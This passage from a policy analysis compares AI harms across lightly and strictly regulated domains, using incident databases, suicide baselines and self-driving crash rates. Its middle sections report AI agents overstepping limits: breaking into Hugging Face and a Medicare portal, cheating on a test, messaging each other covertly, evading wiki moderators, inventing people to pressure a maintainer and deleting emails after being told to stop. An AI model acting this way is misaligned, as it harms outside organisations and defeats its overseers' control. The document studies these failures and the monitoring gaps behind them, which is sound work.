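| 1. Proof of safety before use | 0 | 0 | Developers need not show anyone that an agent or a test is safe |
| 2. Numerical safety target | 0 | 0 | No law sets one |
| 3. Limits on operation | 1 | 1 | Users choose an agent's permissions, and developers choose how to isolate a test |
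| 4. Trained operators | 0 | 1 | Almost anyone can run an agent; companies decide which staff run tests |
| 5. Control of later changes | 0 | 0 | Developers can change either at will |
| 6. Compulsory reporting | 0 | 0 | SB 53 covers only certain incidents, mostly much worse ones |
| 7. Independent investigation | 1 | 0 | The FTC and state attorneys general can investigate consumer products; outsiders usually review a test by invitation |
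| 8. Power to withdraw | 1 | 1 | A company can switch off an agent it hosts or stop a test |
| **Total out of 16** | **3** | **3** | |

If the five prevention questions count double, consumer agents score 4 out of 26 and internal testing scores 5. For catastrophic harm, SB 53 raises the unweighted totals to 6 for consumer agents and 5 for internal testing. The last score is too high for open-source agents, because nobody can recall software that people have already copied to their own computers.

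Consumer agents score the same as chatbots for harm to individuals. But the rubric grades rules, so the score doesn't reflect that an agent can act directly, whereas a person has to act on a chatbot's answer. Under equally weak rules, an agent with permission to act is probably more dangerous than a chatbot.

### Deleted emails, stolen accounts and a $200,000 transfer

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent reportedly kept trying to delete the emails of Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, after she told it to stop. OpenClaw is open-source software that people run on their own computers and connect to their accounts. Yue wrote that she had told it to confirm before acting, couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. Her job is to make AI systems do what people intend, so most users would be unlikely to have done better.

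*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists her case alongside others in which outsiders used an agent's permissions to harm people. In early May, someone on the social network X reportedly used a coded message to make a trading bot linked to the chatbot Grok transfer $200,000 in digital tokens. Later that month, attackers reportedly used Meta's AI support bot to take over high-profile Instagram accounts. A support bot that can restore a locked-out owner's access may also give the account to an impostor, even if the owner has never used the bot.

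Businesses have also had trouble with their own agents. In March, an agent that Meta used internally reportedly gave advice that exposed sensitive data to employees who weren't authorized to see it. This was closer to a chatbot harm because it began with advice. In July, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported that the model had deleted their files and entire working databases without permission, according to OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026). OpenAI had already warned of such risks. AI wrote the OECD's summary from press coverage, so the scale of the damage is uncertain.

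The AI Incident Database added 148 entries between May and July, 11 of them in its group for agents and cybersecurity. Another 11 concerned chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice. These counts are a poor basis for comparing the two groups, because some of the agent and cybersecurity entries describe criminals who used AI deliberately, and Atherton warns that the groups partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The batch also omits several agent cases from late July, including some of the year's most serious, because the editors had not yet processed them.

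### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the company was testing how well several models could attack software, and had given them fewer safeguards than its public products have. It attributes most of the damage to an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release.

Many of the tasks were close to impossible. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test. Agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to leave each other messages, and 93% of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. The agents got onto the internet, searched for answers and got into Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

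Most of the agents had already found the right answers by cheating. Their written reasoning shows that they carried on because they expected the test to check how they had reached the answers, but OpenAI's version didn't check this. Some agents did not join in, and one called the activity "clearly unethical" in its reasoning. The models' own training was therefore a defence that worked in only some copies.

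OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team rebuilt it and testing resumed, but by 8 July the agents were communicating again. OpenAI connected them to the intrusion only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it without knowing whose model was responsible. The agents also reached a customer of Modal Labs, another AI company, and a user's account at a service that OpenAI did not name.

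OpenAI then paused one kind of training for its newest models, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Staff who receive the most serious alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company made these changes itself and could relax most of them without asking a regulator.

OpenAI describes a review by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk, as independent. But Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI set the terms and limited the review to roughly the week of the breach. The review also left out the separate break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The reviewers may have done excellent work within those limits, but an airline doesn't get to choose which period an aviation investigator examines.

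In September, outside researchers led by a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for software developers. The site had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki*. When its moderators began deleting the pages in June, one agent posted a workaround for the others. OpenAI acknowledged it had not disclosed the episode. It later said its review was continuing and the Hugging Face case remained the most serious, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

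### The Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI research agent entered a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI had asked the agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, to research medical spending. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November.

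| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent retrieves public and non-public files |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident during a review of past agent activity |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its website |
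| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces the incident |

The government heard nothing for 83 days, and OpenAI knew what had happened for at least the last 29 of them. The email then took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator. Albanese said the company had taken "way too long" and called the form of the notice unacceptable (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI replied that it had notified the affected organisations and was giving them technical information.

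OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, or of any deleted data. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese also said there was no evidence so far that the agent had obtained personal information. He ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the police. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027. In the meantime, Australia has relied mostly on guidance. *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (GovTech Review, 2026) reported on 12 August that the first publication from Australia's AI Safety Institute offers a framework for managing agents that interact across organisations.

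### Anthropic's three cases and the British test

OpenAI's announcement in July prompted Anthropic to examine 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of these runs, a Claude model gained access to a real organisation's systems. The six runs involved three organisations, and the earliest incidents dated from April. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test environment had left internet access on.

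In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a database and obtained several hundred rows of a real company's data. It identified the system as real in its reasoning but carried on. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems within about an hour. An internal research model stopped once it identified its target as real. Anthropic considers the cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, though it admits that Mythos 5 fell short of ideal behaviour.

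Anthropic told the organisations within five days of starting its review, much faster than OpenAI told Australia. The two organisations it had managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so these cases might never have been recorded without Anthropic's review.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government's testing body, had its own incident in late July. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some of the developers' safeguards. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

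The worst was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. The agent invented people to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI discovered the problem through its general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching the agents as they worked. It stopped the tests within about an hour of the discovery and found no resulting real-world harm.

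The figures come to one run in 23,500 at Anthropic and one in 12 at AISI, but neither is an incident rate for ordinary use. Anthropic's models mostly ran without an open connection, while AISI deliberately provided one. Some of AISI's instructions also wrongly implied that the task could not be solved within the rules.

Meta has since disclosed a similar case, in which a testing error gave one of its models internet access and the model exploited a weakness at another company. Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had different causes but that "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". That fits the companies' own findings. OpenAI calculates that if its existing monitoring had been running on these tests, it would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

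### Does the EU's AI Act cover a model under test?

Much of this activity would not have to be reported. If nobody is hurt, SB 53 requires a report mainly when a model deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. The EU's code of practice sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. A wiki full of agents' messages doesn't fit neatly into either category, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out. OpenAI's promised framework would set the company's own standard for disclosure.

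The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Makers of the most powerful models had to answer additional questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests include a question about whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

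Virkkunen did not name the companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. Both had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover these events. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research or development before that point. The internal model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion seems to fall under both exclusions.

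The text also gives the AI Office some support. Article 55 requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may come from developing, selling or using them. The research exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and the break-in was accidental. A better argument for the AI Office is that GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. Its agents copied private test data from Hugging Face into public view at about the time customers were complaining about their deleted files, so OpenAI would find it hard to describe the model as still awaiting release.

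The exemption therefore looks strong for the internal model and weak for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the lawyers are right about unreleased models, the EU's main duties begin only when a model goes on sale, which is too late for incidents like these. Those duties might never apply to a model that a company keeps for its own research.

### Weak defences outside consumer use

Internal testing scores 3, so these incidents fit the claim that harm appears where defences are weak. They don't fit the version that treats consumer products as the weak point, because no customer was using the agents that broke into Hugging Face or the Medicare portal. A forecast that covers only products on sale would leave these incidents out, so internal testing should have its own row, with the number of test runs as its exposure.

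OpenAI's follow-up tests also provide unusually direct evidence for the causal version of the claim. OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure on the same kind of test could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is closer to an experiment than any comparison between industries, because the defences changed while the model and the task stayed largely the same. However, OpenAI designed the measurement after the event and had reason to show that its public product was safer. Anthropic similarly concluded that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what Claude did.

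The same result shows a weakness in the rubric. Consumer agents and internal tests both score 3 because no law requires their technical safeguards, even though those safeguards can differ enormously. Companies can also remove safeguards for good reasons. Proving a model safe includes testing what it can do at its worst, which requires running it with some safeguards switched off.

None of these cases reached even the lower threshold of one death. The documented harm is to data, money and access to accounts, and the largest sum, $200,000, is one five-thousandth of the $1 billion in the upper threshold. This is partly because the agents happened to reach a platform for AI models, a statistics website and a wiki. AISI wrote that in several of its cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being alert. A forecaster should therefore record the lab incidents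 as near misses for the two thresholds, even where they damaged the organisations involved.

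## Counting harms and dividing by use

Most of the cases described so far became public because a family sued, a company disclosed them or a journalist investigated. They show what can go wrong in each domain but not how often it does. Comparing domains requires a list of harms that covers every domain and an estimate of how much people use each product.

### How the two main databases collect cases

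Anyone can send the AI Incident Database a news article, court filing or other document, and its editors decide whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) requires a specific event, an identifiable AI system, and a harm or near harm that probably wouldn't have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI need not be the main cause, and the account can be unproven because the database records public allegations. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), a review of more than 750 incidents, concluded that some uncertainty about cause, extent and severity is unavoidable.

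Each numbered entry stands for one event, however much coverage it gets. The entry for the Tumbler Ridge school shooting has 45 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page. An event also counts once regardless of how many people it affects. One entry is for the chat platform Discord, whose automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, and another is for a single fake-kidnapping call to a mother in California.

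The editors leave out most cases in which a built-in safeguard worked. They count a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. A domain with good built-in safeguards will therefore have few near harms in this database, even if its own reporting system records many near misses.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses language models for most of this work. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. OpenAI's models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories, and give each incident or hazard a title, summary and severity rating. An entry can take in new articles for four days. Later coverage is likely to become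 a separate entry, so a death, the lawsuit and the settlement could appear as three entries.

By early October 2026 the OECD monitor held about 18,100 incidents and hazards, roughly ten times as many entries as the AI Incident Database. It is better suited to following the news than to counting harms. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, an OECD paper, sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage.

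### The 148 additions from May to July 2026

The table shows how Atherton grouped the AI Incident Database's 148 additions for those three months. The last column counts the entries whose titles describe a death, a suicide attempt or an apparently serious injury.

| Group | Entries | Death or grave injury |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, impersonation and fraud | 27 | 0 |
| Political and civic influence | 25 | 0 |
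| Errors in legal, policy and news documents | 19 | 0 |
| Physical systems, such as robotaxis and surgical navigation | 18 | 2 to 6 |
| Sexual images and abuse | 12 | 0 |
| Privacy, identity and reputation | 12 | 0 |
| Chatbots and self-harm, violence or dangerous advice | 11 | 8 |
| Agents and cybersecurity | 11 | 0 |
| Public-sector decisions, including policing and military targeting | 8 | 1 |
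| Jobs, prices and profiling | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | **148** | **11 to 15** |

Atherton warns that the size of each group partly reflects his own research choices. His main example is Kosovo, where he worked backwards through the local press after seeing reports of manipulated media around the election. Kosovo has fewer than two million people but accounts for 15 of the 148 entries and more than half of the political group.

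The database is also growing faster. In the three previous quarterly batches, the editors added 101, 108 and 109 entries. The May to July batch ended at number 1618, and the numbering has since reached at least 1836, which suggests more than 200 further additions. They include the suicide of a 15-year-old in Lebanon, which his parents blame on ChatGPT, and a disruption of the US National Security Agency's classified network during patching reportedly prompted by AI-assisted security research. Some additions concern older events, such as a September entry on a 2024 knife attack on three small boys in Zurich, which the attacker reportedly planned with ChatGPT.

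The count depends heavily on what editors treat as one event, as agent incidents show. Marcus (2026), in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands*, relays an Axios report of tens of thousands of agent incidents at OpenAI and elsewhere, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. If each had its own entry, agent incidents would outnumber all other entries in the database many times over.

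### Does the cluster survive a filter for severity?

Only 7% to 10% of the entries involve death or grave injury. None of these are scams or political fakes, the two largest groups overall. Chatbots make up 7% of all entries but 8 of the 11 clearest severe ones. Five of the eight involve deaths: a mass shooting and the killing of two students in Florida, a homicide in Maine, and suicides in Montreal and Texas. The other three are a school stabbing in Finland, a suicide attempt, and a near-fatal blood clot for which ChatGPT allegedly discouraged treatment.

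The two clear cases among physical systems are a stroke after sinus surgery with the TruDi system and a fatal crash at a Texas home involving a Tesla whose driver said driver assistance was on. The count could be as high as six because the severity of injuries is unclear from some titles. No entry comes from nuclear power or aircraft flight.

Serious harm in this batch therefore clusters in chatbots more strongly than harm in general does, which gives the descriptive version of the claim some support, though not much. The Texas suicide entry concerns an AI-generated video, and in the case of the two students, the chatbot was reportedly asked about hiding bodies, which may have contributed nothing to their deaths. Leaving out both cases reduces the chatbot total to six. Only one of the 11 chatbot events, the Texas suicide, took place between May and July. Atherton notes that the batch includes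 previously reported chatbot harms and a number of self-driving incidents, so the two groups with most of the severe cases are also two that he had been working through.

Counting people instead of entries changes the order again. The Minab school strike is a single public-sector entry, but it killed far more people than all the chatbot events together. Another entry concerns Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones, which reportedly underestimated the February 2023 earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people there. Nobody has established how many of them better warnings would have saved. If it was even one in 500, and if the alert system counts as AI, that failure would pass the upper threshold three years before Minab, and it would come from lightly regulated consumer software.

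Aviation's absence from the recorded incidents is weak evidence that its defences work. Regulators have approved so few learned functions for aircraft that there would be almost no incidents however good or bad those defences were.

Eleven severe cases are too few to rank ten groups. A forecaster could repeat the exercise on the whole database with the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which scores incidents from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). The sample would be larger but would have the same gaps in coverage.

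### Estimating harm and exposure separately

Recorded incidents can rise because a product has become more dangerous, because more people use it or because journalists pay it more attention. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow a method from epidemiology to separate these causes. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, using incident databases as only a minimum for harm, and compares how fast harm and exposure have grown.

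The trend is "mitigating" if exposure rises while harm per use falls, and "escalating" if both rise. It is "concentrating" if fewer people are exposed but each faces more harm, and "receding" if neither exposure nor harm per use is getting worse. If the evidence is too weak to tell, the trend is "unclassifiable".

Their main case study is about the number of conversations US users have with chatbots each year about suicide or self-harm in which the chatbot encourages it or fails to discourage it. A search of the OECD monitor found 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, but most were duplicates or general stories about chatbot safety. Removing those left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025.

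There were too few cases to show a trend, so the team turned to other data. It estimated the number of Americans using chatbots each week and assumed that 0.15% of them had a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning, the share OpenAI had reported for ChatGPT. It then applied the share of poor replies in OpenAI's own tests to these conversations. The team put that share at about 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

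| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | 3 times as many |
| Those with a poor reply (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 times as many |
| Harm per exposure | 60% | 33% | Down by about 44% |

Mengesha and colleagues classify the trend as mitigating. Allowing for errors of up to a factor of two in the harm estimates and 1.5 in the exposure estimates, they put the probability of that classification at 59%, compared with 10% for escalating and 32% for unclassifiable.

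The totals are probably much too high, because the team applied failure rates from OpenAI's deliberately hard test cases to ordinary conversations. The direction of the trend is easier to defend, because an overestimate of similar size in both years would largely cancel out. But the whole improvement comes from OpenAI's results for the last five months of 2025, which the team assumed also held for every other company's chatbot.

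Yearly totals also don't show the steep fall in the monthly figures after August 2025. Repeating the calculation for each month gives about 130,000 poor conversations in January 2024, more than 600,000 in July 2025 and about 130,000 again in December 2025. On these assumptions, better replies had almost exactly offset a sevenfold growth in users by that December. A forecaster who extended the yearly trend would expect harm to keep growing.

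The study also measures poor replies rather than deaths, so it can't supply the number of deaths per user that the lower threshold requires. The method works even less well for deliberate harm. Mengesha and colleagues couldn't classify cyberattacks and deepfake scams, because attackers don't report how often they try. Scams are the largest group among recent additions to the AI Incident Database, and nobody can yet calculate their rate.

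### Self-driving cars, where the miles are known

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage each year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses those reports to check how informative a count based on news coverage is.

The AI Incident Database revealed very little about the pattern of self-driving collisions reported to the state. From January 2019 to February 2025 it recorded between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while the state received up to 22 collision reports a month. The correlation between the two monthly series was 0.12, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. Allowing for slow press coverage raised it only to 0.20. When each month was sorted into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", the database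 and the official reports gave the same phase in 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

Part of the mismatch may arise because the database series seems to include crashes of Teslas under driver assistance, which California's reports on self-driving tests don't cover. Even so, a forecaster using only the news-based count would have missed most of the changes in the official record.

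The number of incidents in the database stayed flat from late 2020 to late 2024, but incidents per million miles fell. The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), meaning that random variation could easily have produced one as large. Abraham and colleagues take the fall as a sign that growing use, not worsening safety, explains the volume of incidents. They recommend that expert panels read the individual reports and judge the trend, because no formula they tried could do so from the database alone.

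Their test was possible only because a regulator required mileage reports. Chatbot companies publish user numbers when they choose to, and nobody routinely publishes how many operations surgeons perform with an AI device such as TruDi. Weak rules make it harder to show whether a domain is dangerous or safe.

### Suicides that would happen anyway

Suppose that chatbots have no effect on suicide. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* put its weekly users at 1.2 billion in September 2026, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. The World Health Organization estimates the world's suicide rate at about 9 per 100,000 people a year. On those figures,

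1.2 billion × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000

users would die by suicide each year, or about 300 a day. A suicide by someone who used ChatGPT is therefore no evidence by itself that ChatGPT contributed. A thousand such deaths would not be evidence either.

The same calculation can't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' suicide rate by 1%, about 1,080 more or fewer of them would die each year. National suicide rates often change by more than 1% from one year to the next, so either effect could go unnoticed. The small number of lawsuits doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless either, because most families will never see the conversations.

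The lawsuits cite not only the person's use of ChatGPT but also their conversations with it about suicide, often shortly before the death. Some of those conversations would also occur by coincidence. If people in the last week of their lives were no more likely than other users to show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a chat, 0.15% of the 108,000, or about 160 a year, would do so. They must be far more likely to. If one in ten did, there would be 10,800 such conversations a year, even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. The useful evidence is what the chatbot replied and what the person did next. The number of unrelated deaths elsewhere is no defence if the chatbot supplied a method or talked someone out of getting help.

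The figure of 108,000 is also only a rough baseline, because ChatGPT's users don't resemble the world's population. They are supposed to be at least 13, and suicide is very rare among younger children. Excluding those children, about a fifth of the world's population, would raise the rate to about 11 per 100,000 and the expected deaths to about 135,000. Adjusting for old people would lower the estimate, since their suicide rates are high in many countries and fewer of them use chatbots. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that about 18% of ChatGPT's users are American, which would be 216 million people in this calculation. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000, about 30,000 of the expected deaths would be among them.

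A baseline anywhere from 6 to 14 per 100,000 seems possible, which would mean 72,000 to 168,000 deaths. The calculation also assumes 1.2 billion users all year, though the number was lower for much of 2026. If lonely or depressed people are more likely to use chatbots, users would have a higher suicide rate than similar non-users even if chatbots had no effect. Measuring the effect would require comparing users with non-users who were equally at risk beforehand.

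### A flight and a conversation

Comparisons between domains need the same care. Eguiluz and colleagues put the recent chance of a fatal airline crash in the US or EU at one in 29 million departures. Suppose, as a made-up figure, that ChatGPT contributes to 20 deaths a year. With 1.2 billion users, that is one death per 60 million users a year. These rates don't show that a year of using ChatGPT is about twice as safe as a flight, because a departure and a year of use are not comparable units.

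Hours of use give a common unit. If the average flight lasts two hours and everyone on board dies in a fatal crash, a passenger's risk is

1 ÷ (29 million × 2 hours) ≈ 17 deaths per billion hours.

If the average user spends ten minutes a day on ChatGPT, or about 60 hours a year, users together spend 72 billion hours a year. The table shows the death rate per hour of use for 20 deaths, and for the 1,080 that would follow from a 1% rise in suicides.

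| | Airline passenger | ChatGPT, 20 deaths a year | ChatGPT, 1,080 deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual unit | 1 in 29 million flights | 1 in 60 million users a year | 1 in 1.1 million users a year |
| Deaths per billion hours | 17 | 0.3 | 15 |

Whether the chatbot looks safer than flying depends on the unit and, even more, on the number of deaths, which nobody knows. If there were 20 deaths, the chatbot looks twice as safe in the usual units and about 60 times as safe per hour. If there were 1,080, it looks 26 times as dangerous in the usual units but about equal per hour.

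Measuring by the hour also makes long flights look safer than short ones, because much of the danger comes at take-off and landing. Aviation statisticians often prefer passenger miles, and by that measure deaths have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. A chatbot's danger is concentrated in a small group of users. Counting only the weeks in which someone shows explicit signs of suicidal planning would cut ChatGPT's exposure from 62 billion user-weeks a year to about 94 million. If all the deaths fell within those weeks, the rate would be about 670 times higher.

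The airline figure is a poor test of the claim, mainly because it covers crashes from every cause, and learned AI has had almost no part in flying the aircraft. A fair comparison would use deaths per hour that AI functions are in use in the cockpit, but those functions have too short a history to give a useful rate.

A forecast of the next death avoids the problem of choosing a unit of use, because hazard rates are all per year. Even at the made-up figure of 20 deaths a year, the hazard rate for chatbots is far higher than for AI in airliners, where the expected number of deaths is close to zero. The causal version of the claim depends on incident rates, which are best compared within one domain. Comparing deaths per user before and after a change in a chatbot's safeguards, or crashes per mile under stricter and looser permits, would reveal more about the effect of weak defences than any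 comparison between conversations and flights.

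## Testing other explanations for the pattern

Documented deaths and serious injuries cluster in chatbots and other lightly governed products. Weak rules are one of at least five explanations that fit the recorded cases, and a forecaster can tell these explanations apart only by checking their other predictions.

| Explanation | Why harm would cluster in lightly governed use | Prediction the others don't make |
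|---|---|---|
| Weak defences | Too few checks stop a failure from becoming a harm | Adding a check lowers harm per use, even if the product and its users stay the same |
| Heavy use | Far more people use these products | Harm grows in step with use, and harm per use is no higher than in strict domains |
| Open-ended use | The products do almost anything and reach people in crisis | Narrow products under equally weak rules rarely do serious harm |
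| Low adoption elsewhere | Strict domains use little AI, and only in narrow roles | Harm rises in strict domains as AI takes on bigger roles, even if the rules don't change |
| Recording | Harm in strict domains leaves different records | The gap shrinks when one body records both domains in the same way |

Several of these explanations can be true at once. Machine-translation apps have hundreds of millions of users and face almost no safety rules, yet few documented deaths involve them. Weak rules and heavy use don't seem to be enough to cause serious harm unless people also rely on the product for something dangerous. Vulnerable users can't explain every case either, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face weren't talking to anyone in distress.

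Under-reporting is a poor explanation for aviation's clean record. A fatal airliner crash draws investigators and reporters from around the world, who would probably notice if AI had contributed. Under-reporting is more plausible in hospitals, where a death after a missed diagnosis can look like a death from the disease, and it may be that nobody checks what the software displayed.

### How much AI the strict domains use

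Airliner cockpits contain almost no machine learning, and the clearest example, Embraer's runway-overrun warning, only alerts the crew. No learned model is publicly known to control any of the more than 90 power reactors in the United States. Nuclear plants mostly use AI for jobs such as searching documents.

Hospitals use much more AI than cockpits and control rooms do. In a national survey of American hospitals, 71% had predictive AI built into their electronic health records in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices. Low adoption therefore explains the lack of deaths from AI in cockpits and control rooms far better than it explains the small number in hospitals.

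Adjusting for adoption by comparing harm per hour of AI use would be a mistake if the safety regime is the reason for the low adoption. Suppose, as a made-up example, that airlines would use learned flight controls for 10 million hours a year without certification and 10,000 hours with it, and that the controls were equally dangerous in both cases. Certification would prevent 99.9% of the harm, but a comparison per hour would show no benefit.

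Slow adoption has causes besides regulation. Airliners often fly for 25 years and reactors run for 40 or more, so new technology arrives slowly. Conventional autopilots also already work well. Hospitals give some idea of how much the rules matter, because the same hospital can use AI in roles that face very different checks. The FDA has authorised no device that uses generative AI, but many hospitals use it to draft notes of appointments, which normally needs no clearance. The rules probably steer AI towards less closely checked work, though drafting notes is also an easier and cheaper place to start. If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission loosens its rules and plants still keep AI out of reactor control, that would suggest the old rules were not the main obstacle.

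### Driver assistance and robotaxis

Driving is a better comparison because two kinds of AI driving have developed at the same time under different rules. Driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (Supervised), steers and brakes while a human watches the road. American carmakers certify their own vehicles and can sell these systems without prior approval. Robotaxis drive themselves, and California requires companies to get permits before testing them or charging passengers. The permits limit where and in what conditions the cars operate.

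On the eight-question rubric, driver assistance scores 5 out of 16 and Californian robotaxis score 9. Robotaxis score one point higher on each of proof before use, limits on operation, control of changes and the power to withdraw. Driver assistance still scores slightly above chatbots, mainly because drivers need a licence and companies must report serious crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* applies the reporting duty to both kinds of vehicle.

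The power to withdraw a permit has made a visible difference to how quickly regulators act. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had hit her, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. By contrast, NHTSA opened an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in August 2021, and Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles more than two years later, in December 2023. The recall was meant to keep drivers attentive, and within months NHTSA was investigating whether it had worked.

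#### Deaths and miles

People have died in crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance since 2016. *Tesla crash under investigation in US* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports about two dozen deaths in nearly 50 special NHTSA investigations of crashes in which investigators suspected drivers were using the system. In November, Hill and Parkinson found three more fatal crashes in federal filings (*Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, 2026).

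That total says little without the mileage. Electrek reported that Tesla's fleet was covering about 29 million miles a day under Full Self-Driving by late April 2026. American roads have about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so a year at that pace would normally bring

29 million × 365 × 1.2 ÷ 100 million ≈ 127 deaths.

The estimate shows that dozens of deaths could occur even if driver assistance made driving no more dangerous. Fewer deaths are known, but that doesn't prove the system is safer, because NHTSA opens special investigations into only some crashes, and the national average includes old cars, motorcycles and drunk drivers.

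Waymo, the largest American robotaxi operator, had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Tesla's fleet covers that distance in just over nine days. Growth alone can also raise a crash count. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as it added cars, but its crash rate per mile fell.

#### Crashes per mile

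The published rates count different kinds of crash.

| Product and period | What counts as a crash | Crashes per million miles | Human rate in the same comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo without a driver, 2021–2024 | One that people would typically report to the police | 1.28 | 4.06 |
| Tesla robotaxis in Austin, June 2025 to January 2026 | Any crash in the company's reports | About 17.5 | None on the same definition |
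| Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised), 2026 | A "major" collision, as defined by Tesla | 0.19 | 1.5 |

In the table, Tesla's figure covers only major collisions, while Waymo's includes much milder ones. The almost sevenfold difference between them is therefore not evidence that Tesla's driver assistance is safer than Waymo.

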